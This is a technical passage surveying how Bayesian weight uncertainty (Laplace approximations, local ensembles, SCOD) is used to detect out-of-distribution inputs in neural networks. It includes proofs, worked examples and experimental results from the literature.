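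Edeling and Coveney tested their method on a recurrent language model with 1.6 million weights that generates molecules as strings of characters. They estimated the curvature from only 2,000 of the 1.25 million training strings. The dominant direction was usually stable at that sample size, although one run with 3,000 strings gave a very different direction, probably because the Lanczos algorithm had not converged.

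They then sampled weights and counted how many of 10,000 generated strings described valid molecules. The unperturbed network produced 8,692. With the summed loss, sampling in one to three directions left this number almost unchanged. With the averaged loss, it fell to 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. The averaged loss had given good intervals for regression, but here the sampled weights were so far from the trained ones that, with three directions, more than half of the strings were invalid. The experiment did not test calibration or OOD detection.

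*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) applied last-layer Laplace with K-FAC to a small, six-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each prompt contained solved examples of $z = ax + by$ in modular arithmetic, and the network had to infer the hidden numbers $a$ and $b$ and solve one more case. The OOD prompts used pairs $(a,b)$ that never occurred in training.

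When training covered only a few such pairs, the network failed on new ones and its epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, was high. With 256 or 512 pairs, uncertainty fell sharply in the same settings where accuracy on new pairs improved. Low uncertainty on these OOD prompts was appropriate because the network had learned the general rule. Qchohi and Rossi reported average uncertainty and accuracy, but no AUROC or other score for separating ID from OOD prompts.

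Another of their experiments is closer to a detection test. They replaced some of the answers in the solved examples with random numbers, which made the prompts unlike the clean ones in training. Epistemic uncertainty rose with the share of wrong answers, and it rose more for last-layer Laplace than for IVON, which learns a Gaussian over all weights during training. Qchohi and Rossi interpreted the smaller increase as a sign that IVON is more robust to corrupted prompts. The larger increase could make such prompts easier to detect, provided that the scores of clean prompts don't vary too much.

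## What weight uncertainty guarantees far from the training data

Fitting a Gaussian to a network's weights does not by itself ensure that the network will be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. Theorems cover one kind of unfamiliar input, those extremely far from the training data. An ordinary ReLU classifier has almost 100% confidence in its predictions for these inputs. A Gaussian over the weights keeps that confidence below a limit, but the limit can be very close to 100%.

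### Why an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes certain

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\delta$, the point $\delta x$ moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the point cannot re-enter one that it has left, and beyond some distance it stays in a single region for good. There, each logit has the form

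$$f_c(\delta x) = \delta\, u_c^\top x + b_c,$$

where $u_c$ and $b_c$ no longer change. The class with the largest slope $u_c^\top x$ pulls away from the others in proportion to $\delta$, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that this happens for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes share the same $u_c$ in any region.

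For a binary classifier with logit $5\delta$, confidence is 99.3% at $\delta = 1$ and 99.995% at $\delta = 2$. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by a constant, only slows the approach to 100% as $\delta$ grows.

### How a Gaussian over the weights limits confidence

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that a Gaussian over the weights of a binary ReLU classifier keeps the classifier's confidence bounded away from 1, however far the input is from the training data. A Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough.

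The proof for the last layer is short. Let the logit be $w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector and $w$ has mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The features come from a ReLU network, so far enough out they have the form $\phi(\delta x) = \delta a + b$, with $a$ and $b$ fixed. The logit then has

$$\text{mean } \hat w^\top(\delta a + b), \qquad \text{variance } (\delta a + b)^\top \Sigma\, (\delta a + b).$$

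The mean grows in proportion to $\delta$ and the variance in proportion to $\delta^2$, so the standard deviation keeps pace with the mean. The probit formula divides the mean by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the variance. As $\delta$ grows, the size of this effective logit approaches

$$\frac{|\hat w^\top a|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\, a^\top \Sigma\, a}} \;\leq\; \frac{\|\hat w\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}.$$

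The inequality holds because $|\hat w^\top a|$ is at most $\|\hat w\|\,\|a\|$, while $a^\top \Sigma a$ is at least $\|a\|^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The length of $a$ cancels, leaving a finite bound that does not depend on the input. If $a$ is zero, the features stop changing and the same bound applies.

For a Gaussian over the weights of all layers, the argument uses the Jacobian in place of the features. The bound then also contains the smallest singular value of a matrix that describes how the slope of the logit depends on the weights, and the theorem gives no guarantee if that value is zero.

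The proof requires only that the Gaussian have some variance in every direction. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Gaussian need not be a posterior. One with the same variance for every weight, chosen without looking at the training data, would also keep confidence below 1. The curvature affects how low the limit is, but having a limit doesn't show that the curvature contains useful information.

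### How low the limit is

Suppose the logit has a mean of $5\delta$ and a standard deviation of $2\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the probit formula gives a limiting confidence of 98.2%. With a standard deviation of $10\delta$, the limit is 69%. To bring it below 60%, the standard deviation must be more than about four times the mean.

The approximation also makes the first of these limits look better than it is. Far from the training data, almost every sampled logit is so large in magnitude that its probability is close to 0 or 1. The exact average therefore approaches the share of samples with a positive logit, which is 99.4% for a ratio of 2.5 and 69.1% for 0.5.

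The bound that holds for all inputs can be much weaker still, because it uses the direction in which the weights are least uncertain. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is $1/(g_{\max} + \tau)$, where $g_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. If $\|\hat w\| = 1$ and $g_{\max} + \tau = 10{,}000$, the guaranteed gap between the confidence and 1 is smaller than $10^{-69}$. More training data increases the curvature and weakens the guarantee further.

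Moving away from the data can even raise confidence. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by $\delta$ multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of the logit by $\delta$. If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2 at $\delta = 1$, confidence starts at 95.8% and rises steadily towards 98.2% as $\delta$ grows. By the theorem, confidence in such networks never exceeds this limit, but a detector that flags low confidence would still rank the distant input as more familiar than the original.

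Logit variance avoids this problem. In the same example it is $4\delta^2$, which exceeds any threshold once $\delta$ is large enough. However, the squared length of the feature vector also grows in proportion to $\delta^2$, and computing it doesn't require fitting a Gaussian.

### Experiments with scaled noise

To test the theorem, Kristiadi and colleagues filled 2,000 images with uniform random noise and multiplied the pixel values by 100. For each data set, they trained a binary classifier on the two classes hardest to tell apart. On the CIFAR-10 pair, the trained network had a mean confidence of 98.9% on the noise and an AUROC of 11%, so it was usually more confident on noise than on real test images. Last-layer Laplace lowered the mean confidence on the noise to 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50%, and raised the AUROC to 99.5%. It also lowered the mean confidence on real test images from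 96% to 76%.

They then trained classifiers on all the classes, a case the theorem does not cover, and multiplied the noise by 2,000. The table compares AUROC on this noise with AUROC on ordinary OOD images, averaged over ten runs. They used a small convolutional network for the MNIST digits and a ResNet-18 for the other data sets.

| ID data | OOD data | Trained network alone | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal, all layers | K-FAC, all layers |
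|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.1% | 9.6% | 53.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.4% | 98.2% | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 10.9% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.8% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 2.8% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.8% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 80.1% |

On scaled noise, the improvement is usually very large. The exception is last-layer Laplace on MNIST, where mean confidence on the noise was still 99.9%. A limit very close to 1 would produce this result.

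On ordinary images, last-layer Laplace gained between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points in these comparisons. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both all-layer versions did worse than the trained network alone, although Kristiadi and colleagues state that all the Laplace methods improved detection both near the data and far from it. These versions used sampled predictions, which can underfit, so the result doesn't settle whether the earlier layers' uncertainty is useful.

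The choice of prior also favoured the method on noise. Lowering the prior precision always reduces confidence, on both familiar and distant inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose a value that balanced good predictions on validation images against high entropy on uniform noise. The far-away test used the same kind of noise, multiplied by a constant. Tuning the prior on in-distribution data alone might give a higher limit.

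### Adding infinitely many ReLU features

The limit stays above chance because the logit's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make the standard deviation grow faster.

Their construction places many functions $\mathrm{relu}(x - c)$ along a line, with their kinks $c$ spaced evenly from zero outwards. Each function has an independent random weight with mean zero and a variance proportional to the spacing. At a point $x > 0$, only the functions with kinks between 0 and $x$ are active, and each adds variance in proportion to $(x-c)^2$. As the spacing shrinks, the total becomes

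$$s \int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{s\, x^3}{3},$$

where $s$ sets the overall scale. A finite network eventually runs out of kinks, so its variance grows only quadratically. Here, new functions become active at every distance, which adds another power of $x$. Mirrored functions cover the negative side of the line. For inputs with several coordinates, the method averages this variance over the coordinates.

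The result is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The method adds an independent random function from this process to each logit. The process has zero mean, so the average logits do not change. If the training data lie near the origin, which centring and scaling can ensure, the extra variance there is negligible, so the method can be applied without retraining or updating the Gaussian over the weights.

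Far from the data, the mean logit grows like $\delta$ and its standard deviation like $\delta^{3/2}$. The effective logit therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with $C$ classes, the probability of every class approaches $1/C$, which is maximal uncertainty. The proof uses linearized outputs and the multi-class probit approximation.

Confidence can approach this limit slowly. If we add $0.01\,\delta^3$ to the variance in the earlier example, making it $4\delta^2 + 0.01\,\delta^3$, confidence is still 97% at $\delta = 100$. It falls to 69% at $\delta = 10{,}000$ and to 52% at $\delta = 1{,}000{,}000$. A larger scale would make confidence fall faster but would also add variance near the training data.

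In one test, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise images by 2,000 and gave them to a ten-class SVHN classifier with a K-FAC Laplace approximation. The extension reduced its mean confidence from 63% to 27.5%. The remaining gap from the ideal of 10% is what one would expect from averaging only ten samples per prediction, even if the underlying distribution was uniform. If each sample puts nearly all its probability on a random class, the most frequent class gets 27.5% of the samples on average.

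The basic version has little effect on realistic images because its variance is small near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also standardised the hidden layers' activations, using their mean and spread on the training data, and placed ReLU functions on the results. An image with ordinary pixel values can then receive high variance if its hidden activations are unusual. The method needs one scale $s$ for the input and one for each hidden representation. Kristiadi and colleagues set these scales using either the likelihood of validation labels or a criterion that also favours high uncertainty on synthetic outliers, which they made by scrambling and blurring training images.

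The following AUROC values are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN contains pictures of scenes.

| OOD data | Trained network alone | Last-layer Laplace | With extension, tuned on ID data | With extension, tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 87.0% |
| SVHN | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| LSUN | 91.8% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
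| Uniform noise | 96.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The extension changed almost nothing for the CIFAR-10 classifier when tuned on ID data. Tuning with outliers helped on greyscale clothing images but slightly reduced AUROC on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, and increased the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 0.028 to 0.125. The benefits were larger for the MNIST classifier, where AUROC on unscaled noise rose from 84.6% to 99.9% even with tuning on ID data.

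The extension adds little computation. Compared with ordinary sampled predictions, each input requires one more pass through the trained network, a simple variance calculation for each hidden representation, and some extra random numbers. The added variance depends on how far the activations are from their training average, so any improvement from the extension comes from that distance and not from the curvature of the loss.

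### Large inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Both theorems describe what happens as an input's values grow without limit. Image pixels have a fixed range, so a deployed image classifier will never receive noise multiplied by 2,000. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are not images and say the test is for problems with unbounded inputs. These might include sensor readings or financial data, where an error in units can make a value a thousand times too large.

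An unfamiliar input can also have low variance if it is small. In the two-weight model trained at $(1,0)$, with a prior precision of 1, the variance at $(0, 0.05)$ is 0.0025, a quarter of the variance at the familiar input $(1,0)$, even though the prediction depends entirely on the weight that the data left undetermined. A detector based on this variance would accept the unfamiliar input because the model's output hardly depends on any weight near zero input.

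Detecting near-OOD images depends on whether the network's features differ in a way that the uncertainty estimate captures, and no theorem about scaling establishes whether they do.

### Feature collapse

A classifier only needs to learn features that separate its training classes, so it may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. This problem is known as feature collapse. Last-layer Laplace then gives both inputs the same score, as in the earlier example with one hidden unit. Better curvature estimates or more samples would not change this.

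In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and used dogs as OOD inputs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped heavily. The AUROC was only 53.7% for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average relative to the spread of the training features.

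They also tried to measure how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features in networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The classifier learned from labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. It still made errors on held-out images from ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD test set. Larger networks with more training data did better, but even the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, was more than five percentage points below a perfect AUROC.

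Li and colleagues used a linear classifier, and a nonlinear one might separate features that a linear one cannot. Their claim that this shortfall is irreducible for any method that uses the features is therefore too strong. Their result still makes it doubtful that last-layer methods can come close to perfect detection on such data.

With a Gaussian over the weights of all layers, two inputs with identical final features can still have different Jacobians, and so different variances. This makes detection possible in principle, but the Jacobians must also differ in weight directions that the training data left undetermined.

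### Even exact inference depends on the prior

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that using the exact posterior instead of an approximation would not guarantee better detection. Their thought experiment allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Once the training data show that $g$ is correct, no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even at inputs far from the data.

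The same effect occurs in the two-weight model if the prior forces both weights to be equal, so that the model is $f(x) = w(x_1 + x_2)$. With 100 examples at $(1,0)$ and a prior precision of 1, the variance at the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$ is 0.0099, the same as at $(1,0)$. Inference is exact, but under this prior the examples at $(1,0)$ reduce the variance equally at both inputs.

The important prior is therefore the one over functions, which the network's architecture and the prior over its weights together determine. D'Angelo and Henning studied it without approximation by using infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes when their weights are random and so allow exact regression. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the function's value, so aleatoric uncertainty could not distort the results.

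They compared two kinds of prior:

- With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the correlation between two function values decreases with the distance between their inputs, and the prior variance is the same everywhere. Training data reduce the variance only nearby. The remaining uncertainty is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data's density, which is what a detector needs.
- With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the prior variance differs between inputs, and the researchers found no relation between the kernel and distance. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of training data, the uncertainty followed the clusters less well than with the RBF kernel.

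Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved similarly to the infinite ones. The researchers also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images per pair. In one example, the most uncertain ID digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain OOD image, which came from Fashion-MNIST. These extremes, chosen for illustration, show that the two sets overlap, but they are little help in estimating AUROC.

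A prior that is good for prediction can be bad for detection. In another experiment, the data came from a periodic function observed on part of a line. A prior that contained only periodic functions had higher evidence than the RBF kernel and a lower mean squared test error (0.014 compared with 0.029). But it was also confident along the whole line, because one period determines the rest. Choosing the prior by its evidence would therefore favour the periodic one, which cannot detect distant inputs.

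One reply is that architectures can supply a more suitable prior. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and that the two give similar uncertainty on the two-cluster problem. The infinite-feature extension also changes the prior over functions so that uncertainty must grow with distance from the training data. But the cosine result comes from low-dimensional regression, and D'Angelo and Henning expect the link between uncertainty and data density to weaken as input dimension grows.

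Another reply is that confidence far from the data can be justified. If the function is periodic, the predictions along the rest of the line are correct, and flagging them would be unhelpful. Similarly, the small transformer that learned modular arithmetic justifiably became less uncertain about new pairs of numbers once it had learned the rule. On this view, weight uncertainty measures whether to trust a prediction, but does not always identify inputs from a different distribution.

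### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues' main argument is that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its known labels is correct, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about an input from that distribution and confident about one from outside it.

A familiar image can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and networks are less confident about them. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the network's logits distinguished these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

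An unfamiliar image can also receive a confident label. Uncertainty was about as high for striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as for ordinary ImageNet images, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, the usual logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own data, but accepted over 95% of the examples from a different data set for a similar task.

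Epistemic scores can avoid the first kind of error, as with the ambiguous digit, but they avoid the second only if different plausible weights give different outputs for the unfamiliar image.

Li and colleagues doubt that this would help in the long run. They argue that with unlimited ID data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but OOD inputs still exist. As an illustration, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K and fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, its Gaussian over the weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of the trained weights alone.

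This argument assumes that the additional data determine every weight. In the two-weight model, the variance at $(0,1)$ stays at 1 however many examples there are at $(1,0)$, so extra data increase the contrast between the two inputs. Collapse is much more likely in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the last layer had only 512 features and three classes, than in a network with millions of flat directions.

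The choice of score also matters. For a classifier with one logit, let $M$ be the average curvature that each training example adds to the last layer. With $N$ examples, the logit variance approaches

$$\frac{\phi(x)^\top M^{-1} \phi(x)}{N}$$

as $N$ grows, provided that $M$ has an inverse. Doubling the data then halves the variance for every input but leaves their order unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the order. The maximum averaged probability, which Li and colleagues plotted, behaves differently. As the variance vanishes, it returns to the maximum probability of the trained network.

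Ranking by logit variance has a different weakness. The formula above measures how unusual the features are and is closely related to Mahalanobis distance, and Li and colleagues found that the performance of such measures depends on which features they use. Choosing the most useful feature directions for a particular OOD set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But with one of the networks, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. We can't tell from ID data alone which directions a future OOD input will change.

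The alternatives have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put everything else in a third class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. It put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

How much the objection matters depends on what the detector is for. A hospital may want its classifier to keep working on scans from a new machine and to flag only those for which the training data do not support a diagnosis. The detector should then estimate uncertainty about the label, even though every scan from the new machine is OOD. But if a scan shows a disease that the classifier has never learned, every available label is wrong, and a confident answer is an error even if all plausible weights agree on it.

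## Scores from the gradient at a test input: local ensembles, SCOD and sketched Lanczos

A detector can use weight uncertainty without computing class probabilities by comparing the Jacobian at the test input with the curvature of the training loss, as in the two-weight model. For a network with one output, the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a single row, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If a large part of this gradient lies in directions where the training loss is flat, the detector should flag the input.

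Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the training curvature and $g_i$ their eigenvalues. A score of this kind has the form

$$S(x) = \sum_i c_i\,\big(J(x)\,u_i\big)^2,$$

where $c_i$ sets how much direction $i$ counts. The linearized Laplace variance has $c_i = 1/(g_i + \tau)$. Multiplying it by $\tau$, which does not affect the ranking of inputs, gives $c_i = \tau/(g_i+\tau)$. This is 1 in a flat direction and close to 0 in a steep one. Local ensembles, SCOD and sketched Lanczos uncertainty are three detectors of this form. They differ in the coefficients $c_i$ and in how they find the eigenvectors.

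The approach assumes that predictions on familiar inputs depend mostly on steep directions. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* that the loss gradients of typical examples tend to lie along the steepest directions, while the gradients of outliers can point along flat directions.

### Local ensembles

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, call a prediction underdetermined if many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data and the type of model. They consider the networks obtained by slightly changing the weights of a single trained network along its flat directions, instead of training a deep ensemble.

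The method computes the $m$ eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, and removes the gradient's components along them. The score is the length of what remains:

$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \Big\| J(x)^\top - \sum_{i \le m} u_i u_i^\top J(x)^\top \Big\|.$$

The squared score has $c_i = 0$ for the first $m$ directions and $c_i = 1$ for all others. The flat directions are those that remain after removing the steep ones, so there is no need to compute them individually.

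This length is proportional to the standard deviation of the output across the local ensemble. If $d$ is a random change in the weights in the flat directions, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ along each, then the linearized output changes by $J(x)\,d$, which has variance $\sigma^2\, \mathcal{E}_m(x)^2$.

Madras and colleagues argue that the Laplace approximation breaks down for underdetermined predictions because it divides by eigenvalues close to zero. This is true of the formula without a prior, but a prior with precision $\tau$ limits the variance along any direction to $1/\tau$. The variance along a direction with curvature $g_i$, multiplied by $\tau$, is $\tau/(g_i+\tau)$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, this approaches 0 for every positive $g_i$ and stays at 1 where $g_i$ is zero. If local ensembles remove exactly the directions with nonzero curvature, their squared score is therefore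 the limit of the Laplace variance multiplied by $\tau$.

A local ensemble contains only networks near the trained one, so it might miss disagreements that separately trained networks would show. To check this, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random seeds on each of four small tabular data sets. For each test input, they compared the networks' average score with the standard deviation of their predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone age, and 0.50 for a diabetes data set with much noisier predictions.

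### How many steep directions to remove

Which weights count as determined depends on $m$. In the two-weight model trained on 100 copies of $(1,0)$, the only steep direction is $w_1$. With $m = 1$ the score is 0 at the familiar input $(1,0)$ and 1 at the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$. With $m = 0$ the score is the length of the gradient, which is 1 at both inputs. With $m = 2$ no part of the gradient remains, so every input scores 0.

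In a large network the boundary is rarely so clear. If $m$ is too small, the score includes directions that the data determined, and familiar inputs can score high. If $m$ is too large, the method discards some flat directions that would have helped detect an unfamiliar input. Madras and colleagues left a rule for choosing $m$ to future work.

A gap in the eigenvalues makes $m$ easier to choose. Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*, applied local ensembles to quantum circuits with trainable settings. On a small classification task, the eigenvalues dropped clearly after the sixth, so they used $m = 6$. The average score then correlated at 0.86 with the standard deviation of the predictions from 20 separately trained circuits.

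Another guide is the empirical finding, cited by Dawid and colleagues, that a classifier has roughly one fewer very steep direction than it has classes. The experiments of Madras and colleagues fit this only partly. On two ten-class problems, using more than 10 eigenvectors brought no improvement. But on some two-class problems with face photographs, where the rule suggests a single direction, detection kept improving as they increased $m$ towards 3,000, so directions much less steep than the steepest ones can evidently still matter.

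Memory limits $m$ in practice. The face classifier has 1.37 million weights, so 3,000 eigenvectors take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, 3,000 eigenvectors would take up more than 130 gigabytes.

### Where local ensembles worked and where they did not

Madras and colleagues built tests in which they knew what the training data left undetermined. The simplest used a noisy sine curve, with training inputs between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2, and test inputs from −3 to 4. Removing two directions gave an AUROC above 90% for one of the networks, and removing ten worked best. The gap between 0 and 1 was harder than the outer regions because separately trained networks mostly agreed in the gap.

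In another test, they added features to the four tabular data sets, each a weighted average of two existing features. A network could fit the training data using either the new feature or the two old ones, so the data did not determine how to divide the weight between them. For the OOD inputs, they drew the new features independently, which broke this relation but left each feature's distribution unchanged. Local ensembles separated these inputs from ordinary ones better than three baselines that measured the distance to the nearest familiar example, using the inputs, all hidden activations or only the last hidden layer. This is a good test of curvature because the inputs are unusual only in how their features combine, as in the example of the linear model trained on $(1,1)$.

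Results on the face photographs were mixed. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a label, such as whether the person is male, on photographs in which it always matched another attribute, such as whether the person wears eyeglasses. Photographs in which the two differed counted as OOD. The classifiers misclassified at least 90% of these, so detecting them would have been very useful.

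The score has two versions for classifiers. One uses the gradient of the prediction, and the other uses the gradient of the loss. Because the loss depends on the unknown label, the second version computes a score for every possible label and takes the smallest. The table gives the AUROC of both versions and two baselines.

| Label / matching attribute | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbour in pixels | Local ensembles, loss gradient | Local ensembles, prediction gradient |
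|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male / eyeglasses | 73.8% | 56.1% | 77.0% | 36.4% |
| Male / hat | 67.7% | 55.0% | 68.4% | 54.4% |
| Attractive / eyeglasses | 46.1% | 52.1% | 45.4% | 51.9% |
| Attractive / hat | 43.3% | 54.7% | 45.6% | 58.2% |

Each of the two versions beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in one of the four cases, a different case for each version. Without labelled OOD images, a user would not know which version to choose, and the wrong choice could give an AUROC below 50%.

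Madras and colleagues noticed that the loss version tends to do well where softmax confidence does well. For a binary classifier with one logit, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the label. The smaller of its absolute values for the two labels is 1 minus the maximum probability, which is the softmax baseline. The score is therefore this baseline multiplied by the length of the logit gradient's component in the flat directions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.7 percentage points below the baseline's to 3.2 points above it, so the curvature contributed little to these results.

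Madras and colleagues also used the score to choose which images to label next when training on images of handwritten digits and clothing. It beat random selection, the only other method they tested.

### SCOD: the expected change in the prediction

SCOD keeps the Gaussian of the Laplace approximation and asks how much a random draw from it would change the prediction at $x$. Let $F_x = J(x)^\top \Lambda_x J(x)$ be the Fisher matrix of the single input $x$. A change $d$ in the weights moves the predicted distribution by an amount proportional to $d^\top F_x\, d$, measured in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $d$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $d d^\top$ is $\Sigma$, so

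$$\mathrm{Unc}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[d^\top F_x\, d\big] = \mathrm{Tr}(F_x \Sigma).$$

The average has an exact formula, so SCOD needs no sampling. (The true divergence is half this amount, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

For regression with one output and a noise variance of 1, $\Lambda_x$ is 1 and the score equals the linearized Laplace variance $J \Sigma J^\top$. For a binary classifier with predicted probability $p$, it is

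$$\mathrm{Unc}(x) = p(1-p)\; J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top.$$

Sharma and colleagues state that SCOD does not directly use the network's output uncertainty, but the score depends on it indirectly through the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. In the earlier example of a classifier for 4s and 9s, SCOD correctly scores the shoe, with a mean logit of 4 and a variance of 20, above the ambiguous digit (0.35 versus 0.0025). But if the shoe's mean logit were 20, its score would drop to about 0.00000004, far below the digit's. SCOD can therefore miss an unfamiliar input on which the network is extremely confident, even if the logit's variance is high.

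The preprint by Sharma and colleagues gives a covariance equal to $(2G + \tau I)^{-1}$, where $G$ is the Fisher matrix of the whole training set, while the published version gives the standard $(G + \tau I)^{-1}$. The preprint's formula counts the data twice relative to the standard Laplace approximation, which is what happens if one omits the factor of one half in the second-order expansion of the loss. It equals half the standard covariance with prior precision $\tau/2$, so the error changes the ranking of inputs only as much as halving $\tau$ would.

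These are the scores for the two-weight model with $\tau = 1$. Those in the first two rows are squared to make them comparable with the others.

| Score | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(10,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, squared | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Local ensembles with $m = 1$, squared | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SCOD, published formula | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.99 |
| SCOD, preprint formula | 0.0050 | 1 | 0.50 |

Local ensembles treat $w_1$ as perfectly known, so multiplying the input by ten to get $(10,0)$ doesn't change their score. SCOD includes the small remaining uncertainty about $w_1$, which the larger input magnifies. SCOD is therefore the better choice here for flagging inputs of unusual size, and local ensembles are better for flagging only inputs that depend on undetermined weights.

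### Keeping only the top eigenvectors

The trace formula involves matrices with as many rows and columns as the network has weights. SCOD avoids building them by writing $F_x = L L^\top$, where $L$ has one column per output and takes one backward pass per column. With the Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus a low-rank one, $\Sigma$ takes the form given earlier for active subspaces that keep the prior variance, and the score becomes

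$$\mathrm{Unc}(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\,\|L\|_F^2 - \sum_i \frac{g_i}{g_i+\tau}\,\|L^\top u_i\|^2\right],$$

where $\|L\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $L$. The first term is the score that the input would have under the prior alone. Each training direction then reduces it, by an amount that depends on how well the data determined that direction and how much the prediction depends on it.

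SCOD keeps only the terms for the $k$ largest eigenvalues in the sum. The score subtracts this sum, and none of the terms can be negative, so leaving some out can only raise the score. Sharma and colleagues consider such an overestimate suitable for safety-critical uses, where too little confidence is better than too much.

However, a detector relies on the order of the scores, and truncation can reverse it. Suppose that three directions have curvatures of 100, 10 and 0, that $\tau = 1$, and that SCOD keeps only the first. A familiar regression input whose gradient has length 1 and lies along the second direction has an exact score of $1/11$, or 0.09, but truncation raises it to 1. An unfamiliar input with a gradient of length 0.9 along the flat direction scores 0.81 either way, so after truncation the familiar input looks more unusual.

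The published paper bounds the truncation error, but the bound grows with the number of omitted directions, of which there can be tens of thousands. A tighter bound follows from the fact that the squared components of $L$ along orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than $\|L\|_F^2$. The error is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{g_{k+1}}{g_{k+1}+\tau}\,\|L\|_F^2,$$

however many directions SCOD omits. It is small if the first omitted eigenvalue is much smaller than the prior precision.

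The usual argument for a low-rank approximation is that the eigenvalues of the GGN fall quickly. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) reports roughly exponential decay, in line with earlier findings of a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. A low-rank matrix can then approximate the GGN with a small overall error, but the score depends on the size of each eigenvalue relative to $\tau$, not relative to the largest eigenvalue. With 5,000 training examples and $\tau = 1$, a direction with an average curvature of only 0.001 per example has a total curvature of 5, enough to reduce its variance to one sixth of the prior's. More data or a wider prior increases the number of directions that matter to the score.

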